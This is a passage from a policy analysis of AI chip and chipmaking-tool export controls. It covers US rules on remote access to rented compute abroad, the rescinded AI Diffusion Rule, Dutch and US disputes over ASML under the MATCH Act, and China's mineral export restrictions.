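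A safety duty attached to chip sales binds only buyers who want the chips and whose government allows the import. If BIS had written a duty to test models into the H200 licences, most of the chips would still have ended up in storage in Hong Kong, and the duty would have covered very few models. Buyers would have a much stronger reason to accept such a duty in exchange for Blackwell chips, because Huawei has nothing close to them. The AI Overwatch Act would rule out offering Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

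## Chips rented in third countries

China's government can stop an H200 at the border, and BIS can refuse a licence for a Blackwell chip, because someone has to ship the chip to China. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Malaysia avoids both obstacles because the chips stay in Malaysia. Its engineers log in to the data centre over the internet, upload their code and training data, run the job for some weeks and download the finished weights. A slow connection to Shanghai hardly matters for training, because the heaviest traffic runs between chips inside the data centre.

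BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends no "commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether that phrase covered a data centre that only sold computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review, as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

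The Wall Street Journal described one such deal in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was the planned customer. At a TPP of 36,000 each, those chips have the rated computing power of about 5,200 H100s.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to address rented chips by controlling where large clusters could be built. A week before it left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers to decide who could avoid the requirement.

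The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, formed the top tier and could buy more or less freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo formed the bottom tier, and BIS would by default refuse licences for exports to them. The middle tier had about 120 countries, including India, Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Each of these countries had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. One buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and those orders did not count against the quota.

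A data-centre company could exceed the quota by becoming a "validated end user", which required it to protect its buildings and networks to set standards, screen its staff and report to BIS. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives January 15, 2026 as the date the baseline security duties would have begun. Companies from top-tier countries also had to keep at least three quarters of their AI compute in those countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside the top tier.

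The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would have required a licence for most destinations. Models with published weights were exempt. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on American chips.

This rule came closer than any other American chip rule to making safety a condition of supply. BIS offered large clusters to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). In practice, the conditions guarded against theft and diversion, and would not have required a validated company to test its models for dangerous abilities.

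Nvidia called the rule misguided and warned that it would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that 17 of the EU's 27 members were outside the top tier, although the EU is a single market. Most countries had no plans for anything near 50,000 chips, so the quotas would have had little immediate effect on them, but governments disliked being ranked. Malaysia and the UAE had more practical reasons to object, because companies were planning very large data centres there.

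Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS said the rule burdened American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

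The rule then stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the change was itself a "rule", as the law firm Pillsbury reports. The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older licence requirement, for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, to a different section of the regulations. According to Holland & Knight, the uncertainty led companies to ask BIS whether it had stopped enforcing that requirement too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed, about a year after the announcement, that it had not.

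### The data-centre control of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a test based on who uses the chips. The change removed the rule's tiers, its control on weights and its special authorisation for data centres. BIS released the document on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later.

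An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar figure, 750, from TechCrunch. It takes only about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s to reach 12 million TPP, too few to fill five of the company's 72-chip racks.

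WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed as a small order. A customer could still train a large model without exceeding it. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on its H800s to train V3. A customer with 760 chips of the same rated speed could complete that training in about five months. The same customer would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak.

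BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single unit, so spreading one customer's work over several such sites does not avoid the threshold. But a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of several operators whose systems are not connected may stay under the limit at every one. Training one large model this way would be hard, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could be good enough for running copies of a finished model.

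Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of prohibited use, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask. It must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The checks extend past the first customer, since the control also covers a Singaporean start-up that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

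The control also applies to chips that arrived long ago, even if the original shipment needed no licence. An operator that starts selling Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP must get one. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS says it will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained which factors it will weigh, or what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer within the 90 days.

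BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The chips must do nothing else for that customer, and the exporter must file a report. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption is valuable to large Chinese internet companies, but it may be hard to enforce, because an H100 that ranks videos can be switched to training a language model and an inspector couldn't tell by looking at the machine.

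The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS went ahead with the rule by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" of the chips within the country. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of this. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, its provisions on foreign data centres may settle part of the question.

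Officials inside the government evidently disagreed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen this happen to a BIS rule.

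BIS also maintains that much of this was already illegal. It says the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, or chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It advises anyone who understood the rule differently to report themselves. Nvidia was evidently aware of the 50% threshold, since earlier in November it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

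### The new licence countries and the UAE

Apart from its data-centre test, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if suppliers send BIS monthly reports of product names, quantities, TPP and end users. This exemption doesn't apply to the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can buy chips without a licence but needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies.

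The official summary of the rule names five new licence destinations, not including the United Arab Emirates, which Holland & Knight list as a sixth. The confusion is understandable because most chips for the UAE do need a licence, but on separate and much more lenient terms. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS moved the UAE from two restricted country groups to a favoured one in July 2026. The November rule restored older licence requirements for certain country groups, including one the UAE left, so BIS needed a separate provision to keep control of chips going there. Legal 500 reports that BIS presumes it will approve these licences and requires none if the buyer and all users are on a list of approved companies. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that serves Chinese customers is still subject to the 12 million limit.

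For the other five, BIS will consider how well each government's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with American enforcement. This puts pressure on governments as well as companies, as does the agency's threat to impose import restrictions on countries that "tolerate evasion" and lower their status in the US export system.

### What regulators could see at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows why BIS shifted its focus from shipments to customers. It split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police were conducting their own inquiry. Nvidia said it had investigated and found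 no reason to believe that anyone had diverted chips. In November 2026, TechCrunch reported that the US government had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA. None of these reports establishes that the company broke the law.

If each chip cost about $40,000 with its share of the server, $2 billion would buy 50,000 of them, about 65 times the new threshold, measured in H100s. Officials could see purchases on that scale in customs and sales records. They or Nvidia could also count the chips at a data centre, and a technical check of each chip's location could confirm continuously that they were still there. But finding every chip in place would not show who had logged in to use them.

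That information was in Megaspeed's billing records. Before November 2026, no American rule clearly required an operator in its position to give them to BIS. Renting to Chinese customers also looked lawful to much of the industry. Investigators could suspect the company of diverting chips, which was illegal, but if the chips were all in place, no equally clear rule applied to the rentals.

The new rule lets BIS request information from operators through Nvidia and the server makers, which need the answers before they can ship more. It works best on operators that want to keep buying, because those that already have all the chips they need have less to lose by refusing, at least until some chips need replacing. By several accounts, BIS also had only one export control officer in 2025 to check the answers across Southeast Asia and Australia.

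### Malaysia and Singapore

Host governments have far better access to the buildings that hold the chips. Malaysia investigated suspected shipments of Nvidia chips through the country and said in March 2025 that it had found no evidence of them (Taipei Times, 2025). But in July it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for American AI chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. The *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* from Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, tells exporters to compare a product with a list of specifications and to submit an assessment form if it matches or if they can't tell.

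Like the early American rules, Malaysia's permit requirement does not cover a chip that stays in Johor and serves a customer in Shanghai. In November 2026 the trade minister went further and said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two could reveal chips that an operator declared but never switched on or has since moved, but it would not show who rents the chips.

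Singapore has mostly relied on general law and warnings. In April 2025 its customs service and trade ministry warned companies against using Singapore to evade other countries' controls on chips, as WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025) reported. The advisory created no new licence. Singapore said it had no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to obey those that applied to them. It did charge three men with fraud under its own law in a case about Nvidia chips sent on to Malaysia.

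Both governments want the investment. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* reports that data-centre money was surging into the region by mid-2025, but that they risk losing access to American technology if they enable chip diversion. Neither country's measures address the safety of the models that tenants train.

### How much compute China rents or smuggles

Epoch AI's count of roughly one million Chinese-owned H100 equivalents excludes rented and smuggled chips. These could add a great deal to it, but the evidence for how much is weak.

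In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The range is wide because they had to infer it from press investigations and other indirect evidence. If all 140,000 were H100s, one year's smuggling would have added about 14% to the million that Epoch AI counts. The low estimate would have added 1%, which hardly matters for policy. Some of the chips were surely weaker than H100s, and 2024 may not be typical.

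Rented compute is even harder to estimate, because customs records show where a chip went but not who uses it. Adding up known deals gives a minimum. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta come to about half a percent of what Chinese companies own, so ten deals of that size would add about 5%. Counting all the AI chips that Southeast Asia imported gives a maximum, but a very loose one, since American companies such as Oracle run large data centres in Malaysia for customers everywhere. The public evidence doesn't narrow this range much.

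The 90-day deadline may produce better numbers, because every operator above the threshold must tell BIS about its Chinese customers by mid-February 2027 to comply with the rules. The numbers still won't cover operators that don't apply or customers below 12 million TPP, and BIS may not publish them.

### Gaps between jurisdictions

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, argued in April 2026 that separate national regimes leave gaps between jurisdictions. Rented chips seem to be a clear example. Suppose a developer in Shanghai trains a model for its own use on American chips in Johor, Malaysia, in a data centre whose owner is in Singapore. China's rules on generative AI mostly cover services offered to the public in China, Malaysia's permits cover chips that leave or pass through the country, and Singapore has issued a warning about export controls. The EU's AI Act applies only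 if the developer puts the model on the European market. None of these rules requires anyone to test the model during training.

A state that controls the chip supply may be able to close such gaps alone, by attaching conditions to what it sells. The November rule partly supports this. BIS did not need Malaysia's consent to regulate a data centre in Johor, because the operator needs Nvidia's chips. BIS has also discouraged the use of the most likely substitute, Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 it warned that using them anywhere could violate American export controls, on the theory that Huawei had made them with American technology.

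The history of the rental gap doesn't fit Chatham House's argument very well either. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad largely because the United States had written an unclear rule, issued a much broader one and then declined to enforce it. A treaty with Malaysia would not have resolved Washington's indecision, and BIS could have said in 2023, without any treaty, what it said in 2026.

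Even so, a single state has trouble verifying its conditions of supply abroad without the host government's help. BIS can use its presumption of knowledge to force an operator to hand over a list of customers, but checking that list requires access to local company registers and buildings. This is presumably why BIS will consider cooperation on enforcement when it reviews licences for the five new countries.

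So far the United States has used this power only to deny access. BIS justifies the November rule on much the same national security grounds as the earlier ones. The rule's duties concern customers' identity, ownership and compute use. None requires a developer to test a model, secure its weights or report an accident. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the security conditions that validated data centres would have had to meet.

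The exemption for recommender systems is the only part of the rule that depends on what a customer computes, and it shows that an American chip rule can treat some uses differently from others. BIS could in principle use the same approach for safety, for instance by licensing a data centre to serve a Chinese company on condition that the company tests its models before release. BIS has not said how it will judge applications, so it is free to do this. But the condition would apply only to customers with ties to China or the other embargoed countries. If a British and a Chinese start-up rented space in the same data centre in Johor and trained equally dangerous models, the British one would never have to apply.

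## Lithography machines and the MATCH Act

Nvidia is an American company, so the US government could influence a data centre in Johor through its supplier. It has less control over the machines that print advanced chips, because their maker, ASML, is based in the Netherlands and needs export licences from the Dutch government. Since 2022 the United States has wanted tighter limits on ASML's sales to China than the Netherlands would accept. Congress is now close to imposing those limits by law.

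### Extreme and deep ultraviolet light

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light (λ) and on its numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. The factor k₁ represents everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. An immersion machine uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Its limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres.

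Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML spent more than €6 billion and about 17 years developing the technology, partly with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, while Nikon and Canon dropped out. A new competitor would also need its own suppliers. Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors in Germany, and Trumpf makes its lasers there. ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops the light source in San Diego, which gives the US government a legal claim on the Dutch machine.

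A factory without EUV can print one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, and it used the same process to make Nvidia's A100, the chip BIS had in mind when it wrote its 2022 rule. Banning only EUV machines therefore still lets China make AI chips, though at a higher cost.

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors with repeated DUV exposures. Only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, against the usual 80%, according to industry estimates in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers for the same number of good chips, and the repeated exposures keep each wafer in the machines longer. It can partly compensate by buying more machines. One estimate is that Chinese factories had 340 or more DUV machines in late 2026, over twice as many as three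 years earlier. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks the factories cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

### Dutch and Japanese controls from 2019 to 2025

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). It could do so under existing rules because EUV machines were on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on goods with military uses. But Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it was no longer a practical way to add new controls.

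The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 and then pressed Japan and the Netherlands, the two other main supplier countries, to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published a text. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition and etching as well as lithography. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. The Dutch government set the threshold by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns one exposure with the previous one, because repeated exposures depend on it.

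A month later BIS claimed authority over two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government responded by adding both to its own export control list, so ASML could apply for licenses in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

Neither country's list names China. Exporters need a licence for most destinations, and officials decide each case. The Dutch can therefore refuse to license a machine for an advanced factory but approve the same model for a factory that makes car chips. The United States has partly respected this arrangement. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries.

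### The servicing gap

The American restrictions of 2022 covered people as well as goods. They barred US citizens, residents and companies from helping advanced Chinese factories make chips unless they had a licence, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew their engineers. ASML also told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its Dutch and Chinese employees could continue. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies maintain machines in those factories, even models they could no longer sell there.

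Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. A toolmaker therefore keeps some control for as long as the factory needs its parts and engineers, whereas a chip seller loses most of its control on delivery.

Opinions differ on how much control that is. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think advanced tools would stop working within a year without support, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) expects the share of working chips to decline within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself is more sceptical, because most of the field engineers are Chinese and hired locally, so they could stay and do the same work for another employer at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers in DUV machines, which come from Cymer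 or Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply them, but nobody has tested whether it could keep hundreds of ASML machines running.

### What the MATCH Act requires

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close the gap by giving allies a deadline. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate in April 2026. The House committee changed several of the bill's terms within weeks, but press reports still commonly describe the original ones.

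The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the original House bill, covered every DUV immersion machine regardless of overlay, and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) set the same deadline but put more weight on persuasion, calling for "positive incentives". It let officials extend US controls to an ally's equipment only after certifying that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is the version that went before the House committee.

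| | Original House and Senate bills | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days, once | Up to 60 days, once |
| Licences to sell to covered factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences to service machines there | Policy of denial | Licence required, no policy of denial |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |

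The substitute bars "key chokepoint" equipment from China, whoever the buyer is. Equipment counts as a chokepoint if no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Officials would review the list every year, so a tool could in principle be removed once China had caught up. Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that the redrafting kept the countrywide ban on DUV immersion machines but dropped the one on cryogenic etching tools.

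The substitute also restricts a much wider range of goods going to certain factories. These factories include Chinese toolmakers' plants and any factory in China that makes advanced chips, even if none of the three named companies owns it. Existing factories in China that foreign companies still own, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt.

If an ally had not adopted equivalent rules by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American rules on that ally's exports. It could do this directly through a version of the foreign direct product rule, which would cover foreign machines with any amount of American content or with a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The department could also act indirectly by restricting what foreign toolmakers do with essential American parts. The American rules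 could be lifted if the ally later adopted matching ones, and the act would expire after five years.

Washington could enforce this with fines or by cutting a company off from American technology. Cutting off ASML would also do serious harm to the United States, because ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone without Cymer's light sources, and TSMC needs those machines to make Nvidia's chips. Fines and restrictions on particular shipments are more credible threats.

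### The route through the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute on April 22, 2026, by 36 votes to 8, according to the official record on BillTrack50. To get the bill through both chambers, its supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In June, House members offered the MATCH Act's text as an amendment to it. They also offered amendments to limit chip exports and to add a chip security measure, which appears in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Senate leaders put all three into their own package of changes, according to a letter published by American Compass, a conservative think tank.

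The three bills are the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, and the Chip Security Act, which would require location or inventory checks on exported chips. A scandal at Nvidia gave them new momentum. At the end of October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned eleven days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the episode prompted a bipartisan push for stricter controls in the defence bill. The MATCH Act restricts none of Nvidia's products, but it benefited from being grouped with bills that do.

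By December 4 congressional leaders had cleared all three bills for the final package with few changes, though they had not yet released its text and the White House could still ask for revisions. Eastland reports that companies would need US permission to service restricted machines, but servicing would not be banned outright. The Hindustan Times article reports that allies would have eight months, which fits the substitute's 240 days. If the president signed such a bill shortly before Christmas, the Netherlands and Japan would have until about mid-August 2027, or mid-October with the extension.

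### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government's first objection is to the United States deciding export controls for other countries. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma both lobbied Washington against the bill. On November 25, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch were focused on making sure it would not pass, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

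The two sides differ less in practice than that language suggests. The Netherlands already requires licences for the immersion machines that matter most to advanced factories. The United States mainly wants it to refuse nearly all applications and to require licences for maintenance as well. But the Dutch value the freedom to judge each case, and they would lose it whether they adopted the American policy themselves or Washington imposed it.

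European politicians also complain of a double standard, since the United States lets Nvidia sell some AI chips to China. The complaint has some force, because BIS reviews H200 applications case by case, much as the Dutch government reviews applications for DUV machines. An American official could reply that a machine deserves stricter treatment because it keeps producing chips for many years. But that reply would be more persuasive if US policy on the chips were steadier.

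Dutch commercial interests are also at stake. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, according to Zhang, or about €9.5 billion of the €32.7 billion reported in ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. Many reports instead give 33%, which is China's share of machine sales alone. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* labels that figure correctly, but Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) applies it to total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

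ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. The usual estimates put servicing revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or roughly 3–4% of ASML's total, so his figure must include lost sales of machines that customers wouldn't buy if nobody could maintain them. The softer version of the bill should cost ASML less, depending on how many servicing licences BIS grants.

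### Whether a ban would speed up Chinese tools

Dassen also argues that the bill would make China develop competing technology faster. There is some evidence for this. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while foreign controls tightened repeatedly. As with Chinese chips, the controls can explain only part of the rise.

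The argument is weakest for lithography machines, ASML's product. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, but lithography is much further behind. SMEE, China's main lithography company, has an immersion machine, but nobody has confirmed that any factory uses it in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A ban would certainly give Chinese toolmakers more customers, but they would still have to build a working lithography machine. The bill would also cut off their supply of American and allied parts, which should slow them down.

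John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that even without the bill, Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the Chinese market. If he is right, ASML is protecting only a few more years of sales. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps it ahead, but ASML expected to grow again in 2026 even as China's share of its revenue fell, so it can evidently manage with less revenue from China.

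The sponsors' main argument is that export rules weaken one another when they differ between countries. A Chinese factory that can't buy an American etching tool may be able to buy one from Tokyo Electron. The American company then loses the sale, with little effect on the factory. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers also worry that Chinese chipmakers buy equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced ones. Case-by-case licensing can't easily prevent that, because officials approve a machine for the location the buyer gives.

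This reasoning is sound for tools that several countries make. It is less relevant to EUV, where one Dutch refusal has kept every machine out of China since 2019. The bill comes late for DUV machines, because the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A ban on new sales would therefore take time to affect them. Restricting servicing would have a quicker effect, but Congress has softened that part of the bill. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without this equipment "China can't make their own chips". But Chinese factories already have hundreds of DUV machines, and under the latest terms BIS could allow ASML to keep maintaining them.

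A wide ban would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Beijing may also retaliate. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

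### Agreement on denial

The United States could not keep lithography machines from China by controlling its own exports, because no American company makes them. In 2019 and 2023 it got the restrictions it wanted by persuading and pressuring its allies, and each time the ally made the final decision. The MATCH Act would replace that consent with an ultimatum. This may succeed because ASML needs American parts and customers, but the United States also needs ASML. Keeping equipment from a rival is the simplest aim of chip policy, and even that has required another state's cooperation or a threat against it.

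So far, the governments have cooperated only on denying access to the machines. Dutch and Japanese licences depend on what a machine can do and who will receive it. The substitute bill's opening findings refer to military power and technological advantage, and the bill contains no provision on what anyone will train on the resulting chips. The Netherlands applies the EU's AI Act to powerful models sold in Europe, while the United States has no comparable federal law. The two governments could therefore fully agree on ASML's exports and still have no common rule on testing models.

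Such a rule would be difficult to build on lithography. ASML's engineers can see whether a factory is running its machines, but the factory makes chips for customers who may sell them to a data centre, which may rent them to a developer. A safety duty imposed through ASML would have to pass through each of those contracts before it reached anyone who trains a model. The Dutch government could more realistically require a factory to disclose whose chips it makes, as BIS already requires of TSMC for many designers. But Chinese factories would have little reason to answer truthfully if they could lose their maintenance as a result.

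## China's mineral controls and the trade truce

China refines most of the minerals that the makers of EUV machines and Nvidia's chips need, though it doesn't control the machines or chips themselves. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of those minerals in response to American chip rules and tariffs. In October 2025 it also claimed authority over foreign goods, using much the same legal theory that the United States applies to chips made in Taiwan.

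### Where the minerals go

A finished AI chip contains very little of these minerals. They matter more in the machines that make the chip and in the data centre around it.

Gallium nitride chips convert electricity in server power supplies, and gallium arsenide lasers send data through the fibre-optic cables between servers. Germanium goes into the glass core of those cables and, in thin layers, into the transistors of advanced silicon chips.

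The rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. The motors that position the wafer in a lithography machine use these magnets. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide, which resists the plasma that cuts the circuits. Factories also use some rare earths as sputtering targets, blocks of metal that a machine bombards with ions to knock off atoms, which then form a thin film.

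China's position is generally stronger in refining than in mining. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, so it comes from countries with large refineries that extract it. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025. The survey also ranks China first in germanium but doesn't give its share. The consultancy Project Blue puts China's share at nearly 60% of refined output, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* (2025).

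Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) reports that China accounts for about 69% of world rare earth production and 85% of processing capacity. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives higher figures, 91% of refining and 94% of magnets, but cites no source for them.

### From licences to a ban

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) concludes that the controls of 2023 and 2024 mainly responded to American chip restrictions, while those of 2025 were mostly a weapon in the tariff war.

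The clearest case of retaliation came in December 2024, just after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. In *MOFCOM Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), China's Ministry of Commerce barred exports to the US military of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also said it would in principle refuse all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that American companies ran short and that some brought the metals in through third countries.

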